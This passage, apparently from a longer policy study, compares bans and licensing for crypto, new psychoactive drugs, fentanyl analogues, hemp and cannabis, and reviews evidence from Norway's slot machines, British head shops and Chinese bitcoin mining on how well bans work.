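China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, barred banks from handling bitcoin in 2013. In September 2017 it and six other agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which companies raised money by selling new tokens, and stopped platforms from exchanging tokens for yuan. The big Chinese exchanges closed to domestic customers within weeks. Several moved abroad, and Chinese customers could still reach foreign sites.

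The Chinese authorities acted again in September 2021, when ten agencies declared all business connected with virtual currencies illegal. This included services that foreign exchanges offered online to residents of China, and the agencies warned that people in China who worked for those exchanges could face prosecution. The government also moved that year to shut down bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to add entries to the ledger and earn new coins. Miners use so much electricity that a power company can often find them, whereas a person trading on a phone is much harder to spot. Trading and mining both partly survived, in China or abroad.

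Weak agencies are an unlikely explanation for China's crypto ban. China's agencies have large staffs, control the banks and payment apps, and can filter the internet. They cited fraud, money laundering, speculation and, for mining, wasted energy. China also limits how much money its citizens can take out of the country (normally $50,000 a year each), and people can get around the limit by buying bitcoin with yuan and selling it abroad for dollars. Better inspectors would not have solved this problem, because even an honest exchange would let people do that.

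China's ban still stands. In November 2025 the central bank and other agencies repeated that crypto business was illegal and criticised stablecoins for not meeting customer identification rules. In February 2026 they renewed the ban and added that nobody, in China or abroad, could issue a stablecoin tied to the yuan without approval.

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own currency, its own regulators and no limits on taking money out. From 2018, its Securities and Futures Commission invited exchanges to apply for supervision, but an exchange could stay outside the commission's authority by listing only tokens that were not legally securities, such as Bitcoin. Since June 2023, a new law has required every exchange to have a licence. Licensed exchanges must keep 98 per cent of customers' tokens offline, where hackers can't easily reach them, and may serve the general public as well as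 wealthy investors. The commission had licensed about a dozen exchanges by early 2026. Hong Kong introduced a separate licence for stablecoin issuers in August 2025.

Hong Kong's new licensing scheme gave a dishonest firm a way to appear respectable, as had happened with the London options dealers in the 1970s. JPEX, an unlicensed platform, advertised heavily in the city and implied that regulators had approved it. In September 2023 the police began arresting people connected with it, and more than 2,000 customers reported losses of over HK$1.5 billion. The commission responded by publishing lists of licensed firms, applicants and suspicious firms.

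Hong Kong's policy was partly driven by competition. Its government announced in 2022 that it wanted the city to become an international centre for virtual assets. But the difference between Hong Kong and the mainland is due more to capital controls than to the quality of their regulators. Beijing has allowed a licensed market in one city while banning the same business everywhere else.

### Britain reopens part of the market

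In January 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned firms from selling crypto derivatives and crypto exchange-traded notes to retail customers. An exchange-traded note is a debt that a company issues and investors trade on a stock exchange. The value of a crypto note follows the price of a token such as bitcoin, so investors can bet on bitcoin through an ordinary stockbroker.

The FCA mainly argued that ordinary customers could not reliably value these products, because nobody could say what the underlying tokens were worth. It also cited market abuse and theft on the exchanges where the tokens traded, extreme price swings, and the lack of real need for the product. It estimated that the ban would save retail customers about £53 million a year, mostly on derivatives. Nearly all responses to its consultation opposed the ban.

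The lack of a standard contributed to this decision, as did the FCA's lack of reach over foreign exchanges. The FCA may also have been short of staff. It had been responsible for registering crypto firms under money-laundering law since January 2020, and it processed applications so slowly that in December 2020 it had to let existing firms trade on temporary registrations. But it never gave a staff shortage as a reason for the ban, and it objected to the products themselves, as the European regulators had with binary options. One weakness in its case was that the same customers could still buy bitcoin directly, from firms it supervised far less closely than stockbrokers.

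The FCA let professional investors buy the notes in 2024 and reopened them to the public on 8 October 2025. This time it was open about competition. When it proposed the change in June 2025, David Geale, the executive director responsible, presented it as a commitment to "supporting the growth and competitiveness of the UK's crypto industry" and as a way to "rebalance" the agency's approach to risk and let people decide for themselves whether to take it. When the FCA confirmed the decision in August, Geale gave more weight to the argument that the products had become more mainstream and better understood.

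The background supports both explanations. American regulators had approved bitcoin-holding funds in January 2024, and investors in several European countries could already buy the notes. In 2023 Parliament had also given the FCA a secondary duty to promote growth and international competitiveness. The FCA loosened its rules within about two years of getting that duty, as the Bank of England working paper on competing regulators would predict. It is harder to say whether the FCA would have reopened the notes anyway. Token prices were still volatile, and there was no agreed way to value bitcoin.

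The FCA kept the ban on selling crypto derivatives to retail customers. It lets them buy crypto exchange-traded notes, but the notes must trade on a British exchange that it recognises, firms must warn buyers of the risks, and buyers have no claim on the national compensation scheme if an issuer fails. The American options pilot of 1982 was also limited to exchange trading.

### Advice to states with weak regulators

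After several large crypto firms collapsed in 2022, three BIS economists, Aquilina, Frost and Schrimpf, wrote in *Tackling the risks in crypto* that governments could ban crypto, contain it, regulate it, or combine these approaches.

A ban that worked would remove the risk of losses, but it would also prevent any useful innovation. Governments can enforce a ban against exchanges and stablecoin issuers more easily than against activity with no company behind it, but both can move abroad. Aquilina and colleagues would reserve bans for conduct that hurts people who took no part in it, or that does very severe harm. Even then, they often prefer a narrower ban, such as one on advertising or on buying tokens with borrowed money.

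Containment means keeping crypto separate from ordinary finance. International banking standards now require banks to hold a great deal of capital against the riskiest tokens, so that a crash would not bankrupt them. Containment also avoids the appearance of government endorsement that licensing might create. But funds with looser rules can connect crypto to ordinary finance, and investors who lose money may still demand compensation.

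Under the third option, regulators treat a crypto firm like any other firm that does the same job, so a crypto exchange follows rules like those for a stock exchange. This requires someone to regulate, but some services run on software that no company openly controls. The economists suggest starting with whoever controls it in practice. Several firms that failed in 2022 lacked even basic accounts. The economists also suggest reducing demand for crypto by making ordinary payments faster and cheaper, as India and Brazil have done with instant payment systems.

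The economists call the ability to enforce a rule, including the resources to do so, "a crucial element" in choosing among these options. Countries with unstable currencies have the most to fear from crypto, because their citizens may abandon the national currency for dollar stablecoins and leave the central bank unable to steer the economy. But those countries may also be the least able to enforce a ban, and if the trade moves abroad, the government loses what control it had. In the worked example of 100 firms, licensing likewise became the better choice once enough harmful firms ignored the ban.

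The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, reached a similar view in a joint paper that India requested as president of the G20. *IMF-FSB Synthesis Paper* (Ismail, Cabedo and colleagues, 2023) warns that a ban is not an "easy option" and that blanket bans can be "costly and technically demanding to enforce" and can encourage evasion. A government that chooses a ban still has to find and punish offenders, because international standards on money laundering expect it either to supervise crypto firms or to enforce a prohibition.

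They do make an exception for agencies short of resources, which might restrict particular products, activities or firms for a short time while they build up their knowledge and staff. One of their examples is Nigeria's restriction on banks, which Nigeria lifted a few months later. This was a generous reading, because the CBN had set no end date or conditions in 2021, and its order had held up the SEC's attempt to gain experience of supervising crypto firms. A temporary ban of this kind needs a plan for building capacity, like the one the US Congress demanded of its options regulator in 1978.

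Ismail and colleagues do not estimate the cost of a ban or compare it with the cost of licensing. This matters because tokens that cross borders easily are a problem for both. Their better argument is that licensed firms can be made to report their transactions, which helps a government collect taxes and enforce limits on moving money abroad, whereas a ban produces no such reports.

### Which countries ban

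If weak regulators tend to ban, countries with bans should score lower on regulatory quality. The US Law Library of Congress counted nine countries with an outright ban in November 2021: Algeria, Bangladesh, China, Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Nepal, Qatar and Tunisia. It counted another 42 with an implicit ban, usually through orders to banks, up from 15 in 2018. Most of the nine scored below average on the World Bank's index of regulatory quality, though Qatar was well above average. The countries that had gone furthest with licensing, such as Japan, Switzerland and Singapore, scored highly.

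This fits the theory, but the lists are unreliable. Aquilina and colleagues, working from a different survey with information up to February 2022, name only three countries with total bans: China, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan are not among the Law Library's nine. Pakistan's ban was a central bank order to financial firms in April 2018, the same month as India's, yet Aquilina and colleagues treat India as a case of containment. The CBN used a looser category in 2021, when it defended its own order by listing sixteen countries, including Canada, with some restrictions on banks. Surveys that describe the rules in more detail tend to cover richer places. *Crypto, tokens and DeFi*, by Garcia Ocampo, Branzoli and Cusmano, covers 19 jurisdictions, including China and the Philippines but not Nigeria or India.

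Even with perfect lists, the comparison could not prove that regulatory weakness causes bans. Countries with weak regulators often also have unstable currencies and limits on taking money abroad, which are reasons to ban crypto however good the regulator is. The World Bank's index is also a poor measure of enforcement capacity. It reflects how far experts and businesses think a government's rules help private business to grow, so a habit of banning things can itself lower a country's score. It does not measure whether the agency in charge of crypto has any staff.

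A ban may also be the cause of an agency's inexperience. Some bans may have little effect in practice. China ranked tenth in the world for crypto adoption in 2022, the year after its total ban, on an index from the research firm Chainalysis. Changes within one country over time are better evidence, because much else about the country stays the same. Pakistan set up a licensing authority for crypto in 2025, and its records from before and after may eventually show whether its regulators had become more capable or its politicians had changed their minds.

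## Drugs: blanket bans on substances that could not be assessed in time

Unlike the central banks that cut off crypto exchanges, drug regulators often don't know what they are banning, because a chemist can put a new drug on sale before anyone else has studied it. Most countries control drugs with a list, and a substance stays legal until officials add it. To add one, they usually need evidence of harm, advice from an expert committee and an order from ministers or a vote in parliament.

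### How a chemist outruns a list

JWH-018 is a laboratory compound that acts on the same brain receptors as cannabis. Sellers sprayed it on dried herbs and sold the mixture as incense. When governments banned it by name, many sellers moved to AM-2201, which differs by one fluorine atom. Britain anticipated this in 2009 by banning a whole chemical family that included both compounds. Sellers then turned to drugs such as UR-144, which has a different ring of carbon atoms from the one named in the legal description.

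New Zealand's list of controlled drugs fell far behind the market. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) reports that listing a drug could take up to two years after the expert committee recommended it. From August 2011 the government could also issue emergency notices, and it used them on 22 compounds in about two years. By 2013 between 200 and 300 unregulated substances were on the market. At the pace of the emergency notices, officials would have needed about seventeen years to deal with 200 of them, even if no new ones had appeared.

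Hiring more scientists would have helped only a little, because the agency lacked knowledge more than staff. A maker can cheaply alter a molecule, while officials learn what the new version does to people from expensive trials or from hospital admissions, and they have to start over each time the maker alters it again.

### Ireland and Britain: illegal unless exempt

A wave of "head shops" in Ireland openly sold substances that imitated cannabis or cocaine but were not on the list of controlled drugs. In May 2010 the government added more than 100 substances to the list. New substances quickly emerged whenever officials tried to list existing ones (legalblog.ie, *Psychoactive Substances*). That August a second law came into force. The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, described it as a "catch all" prohibition on selling unregulated psychoactive substances for human consumption (drugsandalcohol.ie,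 2010).

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 works in a similar way. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) contrasts it with the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which lists forbidden drugs. The 2016 Act defines psychoactive substances very widely and then exempts some, such as food and alcohol. It forbids making and supplying these substances but generally not possessing them for personal use.

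Under a list of banned drugs, the state has to show that a drug deserves a ban before selling it becomes an offence. The Irish and British Acts instead make it an offence to sell any psychoactive substance, including newly invented ones, unless an exemption applies. Officials no longer have to show that the substance is harmful, but prosecutors must still prove in court that it is psychoactive. A maker who thinks a product is safe has no approval process to go through.

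Prosecutors can find it hard to prove that a substance is psychoactive. The British Act defines a substance as psychoactive if it affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The definition doesn't require harm, so coffee would qualify if the Act didn't exempt caffeine. For a new compound there may be no human studies, and a laboratory test can show that it binds to a receptor but not how it makes people feel. The government postponed the Act's start from April to May 2016 because of doubts about the meaning of "psychoactive".

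It was soon unclear whether the definition covered poppers, a group of inhaled chemicals called alkyl nitrites. The government's drug advisers judged that poppers act on muscles and have no direct effect on the central nervous system, and ministers accepted that the Act didn't cover them (*Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*). In 2018 the Court of Appeal held in another case that an indirect effect could be enough for a substance to be covered, which put that advice in doubt.

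Everyone agreed that laughing gas was psychoactive, but dentists and midwives use it, and the Act exempts medicines. In August 2017 judges in two English courts accepted that the gas was exempt, and the defendants went free (Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion*). That autumn four people who had already been convicted over the gas asked the Court of Appeal to hear their cases, but the judges refused in *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017). Even so, in November 2023 ministers went back to the list of controlled drugs under the 1971 Act and added laughing gas, partly so that police could act against people who merely possessed it.

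Ireland had fewer arguments in court because it brought few cases. Irish police didn't need to analyse every packet, since head shops traded openly at known addresses. Most of the shops closed. In Irish Legal News's *Controversial ban on new psychoactive substances succeeds in reducing health problems*, Bobby Smyth, a doctor who has studied the ban's health effects, said people had worried about proving a new substance "psychoactive", but the shopkeepers "decided not to take their chances in court". Smyth knew of only one or two prosecutions. Irish legislators had also foreseen that a seller might label a drug as something else, so Section 3 of the Irish Statute Book's *Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010* (2010) directs judges to consider what the seller said or wrote about the product.

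A vague definition can therefore work against businesses that could lose their premises, but it does much less against street dealers and doesn't help the police find them. According to Connolly (2012), in *Impact of legislation to control head shops*, the drug policy researcher Peter Reuter was "extremely critical" of the Irish approach and of the government's analysis of its likely impact. The UK government's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* found that open sales had largely ended.

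### New Zealand's offer to makers

New Zealand also banned every unapproved psychoactive product as a precaution, but makers could seek approval. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2013), a new regulator inside the health ministry could approve a product if trials and expert advice showed that it posed "no more than a low risk of harm". New Zealand shifted the burden of proof further than Ireland or Britain did, because makers had to produce and pay for the safety evidence.

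Parliament passed the Act in July 2013, before officials had written the rules for applications. Taking every product off sale until the rules were ready might have left no industry to apply, so late in the drafting legislators had added an interim period in which existing products could stay on sale with temporary approval (New Zealand Drug Foundation, *Our psycho psychoactive legislation*). Corner shops and supermarkets had to stop selling them at once, and other shops needed a licence. Officials allowed 47 products on this interim market (Rychert 2017, *A critical analysis of New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013*).

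The regulator had no trials to go on, so it scored products by the severity of the bad reactions that users and doctors had reported. This kind of supervision worked only after somebody had been hurt. The regulator withdrew five products in January 2014, including "AK47" and "Voodoo", and recalled six more at the start of May. The older, milder synthetic cannabis compounds were already illegal. *Legal highs* (2015), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, points out that the government had therefore given temporary approval to newer compounds whose harms doctors barely understood.

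The licensing rules also made the trade more conspicuous. Fewer shops could sell the products, so customers gathered outside those that did, and residents protested. Rychert interviewed 30 politicians, officials, health workers and people in the industry, who also complained about slow product withdrawals and about how long the permanent rules were taking. In a survey of 834 people police had arrested, respondents rated the approved synthetic cannabis as a greater health risk than alcohol, tobacco and many illegal drugs.

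Then animal welfare campaigners objected that makers would have to test recreational drugs on animals. People marched in the streets, and a petition gained more than 40,000 signatures. On 8 May 2014, four months before a general election, Parliament cancelled every interim approval and licence and forbade the expert committee to rely on animal trials when it approved a product. The committee could still use an overseas animal trial as evidence that a product was too dangerous.

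The permanent rules for product applications came into force that November. They required evidence on matters such as oral toxicity and harm to an unborn child, for which no alternative to animal tests existed (TalkingDrugs, *New Zealand regulation of new psychoactive substances doomed to fail*). Makers could therefore apply for approval but could not supply the required evidence. An application costs NZ$175,000, and an approved product costs NZ$88,000 a year. The New Zealand Ministry of Health warns that the first approval would take at least two years.

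By the 2018 review, the regulator had received no application to make or sell a product, though it had issued some licences for research. Guidance from the New Zealand Police, *Drugs part 13 psychoactive substances* (2022), still recorded no approved products and no licensed shops. There is no sign of an approval since. The ban on animal evidence was still in the Act in July 2026.

The ministry mainly blamed the animal rule. Rychert agrees that it is likely to block the scheme, but thinks the government may also have underestimated the time, money and planning that a legal drug market needs. We can't tell from the record which problem would have stopped the scheme. Makers had no permanent rules to apply under until May 2014, and they could not satisfy the rules in force after that, so nobody found out whether a company would pay to prove a recreational drug safe. New Zealand was also a small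 country with no foreign handbook to copy, and in Mulligan and Shleifer's model the fixed costs of regulation matter most under those conditions.

In practice, the Act has been a weak blanket ban. Convictions under it rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and in 2018 the coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to synthetic drugs. Legislators wrote its penalties for a market in low-risk products, so it gave police no power to let a drug shipment go through under surveillance, which is how they often find the organisers. In 2019 Parliament moved two of the most dangerous synthetic cannabis compounds into the strictest class of the old list.

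The New Zealand case shows a difficulty with requiring developers to prove safety. An honest applicant must be able to meet the standard of proof. Otherwise nobody gets a licence, the scheme amounts to a ban, and the agency gains no experience of supervising anyone.

### Fentanyl and its relatives

Fentanyl is an opioid that doctors use for severe pain and dealers sell illegally. In the 2010s American dealers were receiving slightly altered versions, mostly from China, faster than the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could list them. A 1986 law let prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as illegal if it was "substantially similar" to a listed one. But they had to prove the similarity in each case, and chemists could disagree about it in front of a jury.

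In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency powers to ban the whole family. It described the parts of the fentanyl molecule that chemists usually alter and the changes they make, such as swapping one ring for another or replacing the short chain of atoms at one end. Any drug that resulted from such a change became illegal unless another rule already covered it. The order was temporary, and Congress kept extending it until the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025.

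This line is clearer than the British one because a chemist can determine a sample's structure with standard equipment and check it against the description without knowing the drug's effects. In Kaplow's terms, Congress replaced a standard, "substantially similar", with a rule.

The rule is clear because it covers the whole family, including compounds that nobody has tested. Some may have no effect, and scientists warned that others might be useful, perhaps even as antidotes that block opioids. Scientists also objected to the paperwork needed to study drugs in the strictest category, and the 2025 Act eased some of it. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a quicker way to remove compounds that turned out to be harmless, but the Act does not include one.

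A ban on a chemical family also doesn't cover drugs with a different core structure. Nitazenes, another group of powerful opioids, are one example, and the DEA began listing them one at a time in 2020.

### Hemp: a loophole, a missing standard and a ban

Hemp and marijuana are the same plant species, and American law separates them by how much THC, the main intoxicating compound, they contain. In 2018 Congress legalised hemp with no more than 0.3 per cent of one kind, delta-9 THC, by dry weight. A four-gram gummy sweet can contain 12 milligrams within that limit, which is more than a typical dose of 5 or 10. The limit also did not cover close relatives such as delta-8 THC. Companies were soon selling both compounds in sweets and drinks at petrol stations.

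The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first considered another hemp extract, cannabidiol or CBD, which doesn't intoxicate. In January 2023 it announced that its rules for food and dietary supplements did not suit CBD (Woodcock, in *FDA Concludes that Existing Regulatory Frameworks for Foods and Supplements are Not Appropriate*). It had not found enough evidence to determine how much CBD people could take, and for how long, before it harmed them. It also had "only limited tools" for managing the risks under its existing powers. So it refused to write rules allowing CBD in food and supplements, and asked Congress for a new system with labels, content limits and perhaps a minimum age.

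Congress didn't create one. The FDA sent warning letters to sellers of intoxicating hemp products, but many of the products stayed on sale. Congress instead changed the definition of hemp in November 2025, in the law that ended a government shutdown. Senator Mitch McConnell added the change because of the intoxicating products that the 2018 law had made legal (FDA Law Blog's *Changes to "Hemp" Definition Set to Close the Farm Bill Loophole* (2026)). The new definition counts every kind of THC, excludes cannabinoids (the plant's family of active compounds) made in a laboratory, and limits a finished product to 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container. A packet of ten 5-milligram gummies contains 125 times that amount.

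The ban was to start on 12 November 2026. In August the Senate voted to delay it until 11 December as part of a bill to keep the government funded, although Roll Call's *Stopgap funding bill's hemp troubles aren't over* (2026) reported that House Republicans were divided over the delay. The House agreed at the start of September. The delay covered most of the ban, but products with cannabinoids that the plant can't produce naturally have been illegal under federal law since 12 November (Angell, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*, 2026).

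In early December the rest of the ban was still due to start on the 11th. Two senators had introduced a bill on 17 November to replace it with a licensing-style system that would set a minimum age of 21 and require independent testing and child-resistant packaging. Farmers from 13 states asked Congress for something similar (Angell (2026), in *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban*), but Senator Ted Budd and 13 other Republicans urged President Trump to oppose any further delay. According to an industry group, the limits would remove 95 per cent of hemp cannabinoid products from sale (Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*).

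The FDA's weakness only partly explains the hemp ban. Nearly three years before the ban, the agency said that it lacked both a standard and the right powers. But it was asking for the means to supervise, and Congress could have supplied them. Some states had already shown that supervision was possible. Tennessee passed a law in 2025 to license sellers of intoxicating hemp products, with age limits and testing (Mondaq's *Congress moves to redefine hemp*), and Minnesota allows low-dose drinks and edibles. The federal ban makes many of these products illegal while the state licences remain in force.

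Enforcing the ban still requires knowledge that the FDA lacked. Congress gave the agency 90 days to publish lists of the cannabinoids that occur naturally in the plant and of those with effects like THC's. Without these lists, a seller or police laboratory can't always tell what counts towards the 0.4-milligram limit. They were still missing in late September 2026, more than seven months late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026). The service's earlier note, *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025), warned that the FDA and the DEA may not have the resources to enforce the ban broadly. The head of Minnesota's cannabis office expects the products to stay on sale in the state, but in fewer shops.

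### Did competition legalise cannabis?

Federal law still forbids marijuana, but by the end of 2024 voters or legislators in 24 states had legalised recreational use by adults. A popular explanation is that states did this to stop losing customers and tax revenue to neighbours with legal shops. If so, it would be regulatory competition on a large scale.

Competition with legal shops in other states doesn't explain the first legalisations, because no state had such shops when Colorado and Washington legalised cannabis in 2012. Citizens put the question on the ballot themselves in those two states and in 11 of the 22 that have legalised since. In New Jersey and Maryland, legislators referred the question to voters. Only nine states legalised through an ordinary vote of the legislature, and none of those nine lets citizens put a law of this kind on the ballot. Politicians in the early states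 mostly followed the voters, and the governors of both Colorado and Washington had opposed the measures.

Voters may also care about tax revenue, and the Colorado campaign promised some of it to school buildings. But that is an argument for taxing a drug rather than pursuing dealers, as Becker and colleagues would advise, and it would apply even to a state with no neighbours. The larger change was in public opinion, with support for legalisation in Gallup's polls rising from 12 per cent in 1969 to 50 per cent in 2011 and 68 per cent in 2020.

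Competition between states is easier to find in the north-east after 2018, when Massachusetts opened its first cannabis shops. Rhode Island's governor, Gina Raimondo, had resisted legalisation for years, but in January 2019 she said she had changed her position mainly because of what neighbouring states were doing. In 2021 Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut complained to legislators that Massachusetts shops were advertising to Connecticut residents, and argued against leaving the market to them. Connecticut legalised that year and Rhode Island in 2022. New York legalised in March 2021, less than five months after New Jersey's voters approved legalisation.

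These statements are the kind of contemporary evidence that would establish competition, but other states faced the same pressure and did not respond by legalising. Wisconsin's legislative budget office estimated that its residents paid Illinois about $36 million in cannabis taxes in 2022. The Democratic governor wanted to legalise, but the Republican legislature refused. Pennsylvania's governor has made the same complaint about five of the state's six neighbours, but had not persuaded the state Senate to legalise by the end of 2025. Idaho kept its ban while four neighbouring states opened shops. Nebraska and Oklahoma responded to marijuana arriving from Colorado by asking the Supreme Court in 2014 to strike down Colorado's law, but the Court declined to hear the case.

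Party control predicts the legislatures' votes better than geography does. In eight of the nine states where legislators acted on their own, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers. The exception was Vermont, where a Republican governor signed the bill. Three of the eight, Illinois, Virginia and Minnesota, legalised before any state on their land borders had a legal shop. Losing business to neighbouring states probably gave sympathetic politicians a good argument and led some to act sooner, but it rarely changed opponents' minds. Iowa may provide another test, since three of its neighbours already have shops and its incoming governor said in November 2026 that legalisation could raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

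The states could compete only because the federal government let them, much as they could license sports betting only after the Supreme Court struck down the federal law. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to use their "limited" resources on matters such as sales to children and smuggling between states, and to leave most state-regulated businesses alone. It withdrew that guidance in 2018, but few prosecutions followed. Marijuana Moment notes that since 2014 Congress has also barred the department from spending money to interfere with states' medical cannabis programmes. The federal government had always depended on state and local police for most marijuana arrests, so once a state stopped making them, too few officers were left to enforce the federal ban there.

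## What measurements show about the effects of bans

A ban removes much of the data that would show whether it worked, because street dealers don't keep accounts that can be added up, as licensed shops do. Researchers have to estimate the remaining trade from surveys, death records, helpline calls or internet traffic, and most of these sources are biased in a fairly predictable direction.

### Counting what people hide

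Surveys usually underestimate how much banned activity takes place. People may deny breaking a law, and those who break it most often tend to be in prison, homeless or unlikely to answer the phone. If a ban makes people more likely to lie, surveys will also exaggerate how much it reduced the activity. In gambling surveys, many players can't tell whether a website has a licence and often report illegal sites as legal, which makes the licensed share look too high.

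Death records don't depend on people being honest about their drinking, but they measure harm rather than use. If banned drink is stronger or contaminated, poisoning deaths can rise while drinking falls. Historians of drinking often use deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease. These deaths fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, because the liver partly recovers, but a drinker who starts again may take decades to die of it. So if a ban works only for a few years, cirrhosis deaths will make it look successful for much longer.

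Seizures can make a ban look more or less effective than it is, as with the Dutch fireworks, and so can arrests. Internet addresses make a ban look more effective than it is, because a person who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) seems to be in another country. Counts of visits to illegal websites can be too high because they include people who leave without spending anything, or too low because they miss sites that keep changing their address. Official revenue figures usually include only legal firms, so they overstate any fall in total revenue.

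### Norway's slot machines

In 2005 between a fifth and a quarter of Norwegians played slot machines, which more than 100 private firms had placed in shops, bus stations and other public places. The government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes in July 2006 and removed them all a year later. From 2009 the state-owned operator installed less harmful machines, about a fifth as many as before, which work only with a personal card and limit how much a player can lose.

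*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined telephone surveys of about 28,000 respondents from 2005 to 2018. An estimated 18.7 per cent of Norwegians played slot machines in an average year from 2005 to 2007, and 1.5 per cent did from 2008 to 2013. The share who gambled on anything fell from 82.1 to 76.3 per cent. The share who used foreign gambling websites rose from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent, which equalled about 4 per cent of the fall in slot players. Participation also rose slightly at bingo halls, some of which still had similar machines.

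The revenue figures are less favourable to the ban. In 2005 slot machines brought in about 5.3 billion kroner, 45 per cent of the market's revenue of 11.7 billion. By 2008 total revenue had fallen by 3.8 billion, so growth in other games had made up for about 28 per cent of what the machines used to earn. Some of that growth might have happened without the ban. If the total omits foreign websites, though, players replaced a larger share of their spending.

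Problem gambling seems to have fallen too. Calls to the national helpline dropped from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, about twice the percentage fall in revenue. Surveys put problem or at-risk gamblers at 5.5 per cent of the population in 2005 and 3.6 per cent in 2008. The figure had risen to 4.5 per cent by 2019, when far more people were gambling on their phones, though the surveys used different methods.

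There are reasons for caution about these results. Only about one in ten of the people the interviewers tried to reach in June 2010 took part. Engebø worked for the Norwegian gaming authority. The study had no comparison country, and gambling was also falling in Sweden and Denmark, although more gradually in Sweden.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, followed a group of gamblers from 2007 to 2009 and found no significant change in how many had gambled during the year, even among those with a gambling problem. But by this measure, someone who gave up slot machines and bought a single lottery ticket was still gambling. A separate study of 1,293 former slot players, with interviews before and after the slot machine ban, found that they gambled less often and had fewer problems.

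Changes in who sought treatment suggest that some gamblers switched from slot machines to other forms of gambling. Science Norway reports on a study of 99 patients at a clinic in Bergen, in which slot players fell from a majority of those in treatment to a third. The sample is too small to show whether the number of people who developed problems with online betting also grew.

### Britain's head shops

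Britain's 2016 Act, which banned the sale of almost any psychoactive substance, clearly reduced the number of shops selling such drugs. Six months after it took effect, police forces had counted 31 head shops that had shut and 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, according to the UK government's review. Many had done so before the Act took effect. Of 104 British websites that the National Crime Agency was monitoring, 38 disappeared, 30 stopped selling the drugs, 17 announced a move to the EU and 19 stayed open. By August 2017, only three of these websites were still selling from Britain.

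Use of these drugs also fell. Based on a household survey, an estimated 244,000 people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales had used one in the year before the Act, 143,000 in the next survey year and 121,000 in the year after that. The margins of error are wide, but the first drop was statistically significant. The true drop may have been larger, because the answers of everyone interviewed in the first year of the ban also covered some months before it.

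The pattern of answers suggests that people did not become more reluctant to admit using a newly banned drug. Use was steady, at 0.1 per cent, among people who reported no other illegal drug. It fell from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent among those who did report one, and they were presumably no more embarrassed to admit it than before. These people weren't put off by breaking the law, so higher prices and fewer sellers are likelier reasons for the fall. Crew, a Scottish drugs charity, reported that the price of a gram of synthetic cannabis had risen from £7 to £12 in three years.

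The household survey leaves out prisoners and covers homeless people poorly, and the results for these groups were worse. In Scotland, 18 per cent of prisoners reported using the drugs in prison in 2017, up from 11 per cent in 2015. Drug workers in about half the areas that one charity surveyed saw no change among vulnerable users. But among 38 homeless users studied in Exeter, regular use fell from 61 to 25 per cent between July 2016 and February 2017.

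The share of users who had last bought from a shop fell from 25 to 13 per cent, and the share who had last bought from a stranger rose from 2 to 8 per cent. In Manchester, outreach workers saw street dealers who also sold heroin and crack appear near the closed head shops almost at once. Cocaine and ecstasy use rose in the household survey a year later, but mostly in different age groups from those who had given up the banned drugs, so the survey can't show whether people switched. Deaths linked to the banned drugs fell in England and Wales and rose significantly in Scotland.

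The review had no comparison group, because the Act covered the whole country. The Act's effects were also hard to separate from those of a later decision, in December 2016, to put many synthetic cannabis compounds under the stricter 1971 law. Police in Scotland had closed most of the shops there in late 2015, so some of the change came before the ban. But laughing gas, which the Act covered, gives a rough check. About 2.3 per cent of adults used it before the ban, and about the same share used it afterwards. Dentists, caterers and hospitals had no reason to stop buying it, so users could still get it.

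### Bitcoin miners leave China, and some stay

Researchers can calculate how much computing power bitcoin miners use worldwide from how quickly the network produces new blocks, so nobody can hide the total. It fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, when China cracked down on mining. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) notes that this was roughly China's share at the time, which suggests that Chinese miners nearly all switched off at once. China's share had been as high as 75.5 per cent in September 2019, and *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs 2021) shows that it was already falling sharply before the crackdown.

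Working out where the machines went is harder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets location data from mining pools, in which many miners combine their computers and share the rewards. According to its *Methodology*, the participating pools covered between 32 and 38 per cent of the network, and the Centre infers each miner's location from its internet address. On this measure, China's share of the world's mining was zero in July and August 2021 and 22 per cent in September.

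Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that a number of miners had carried on in secret, disguising their location, and stopped disguising it once they felt safer. Germany's and Ireland's shares had been oddly high, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Since the worldwide total had fallen by 38 per cent, most Chinese machines must have been off in June. Some then secretly restarted in China over the summer.

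In January 2022 China had 21 per cent of the Bitcoin network's computing power. The network had recovered to about its old size, so this was more than half of what China had just before the ban. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) ranks China third in the third quarter of 2026, with 12.2 per cent. That is more computing power than China had before the ban, though newer machines do much more with the same electricity. Such estimates come from the mining industry and rely on methods outsiders can't easily check, but equipment sales also suggest that substantial mining continues in China. *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* (Coinspeaker, 2025) reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, got 30.3 per cent of its revenue from China in 2024, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022.

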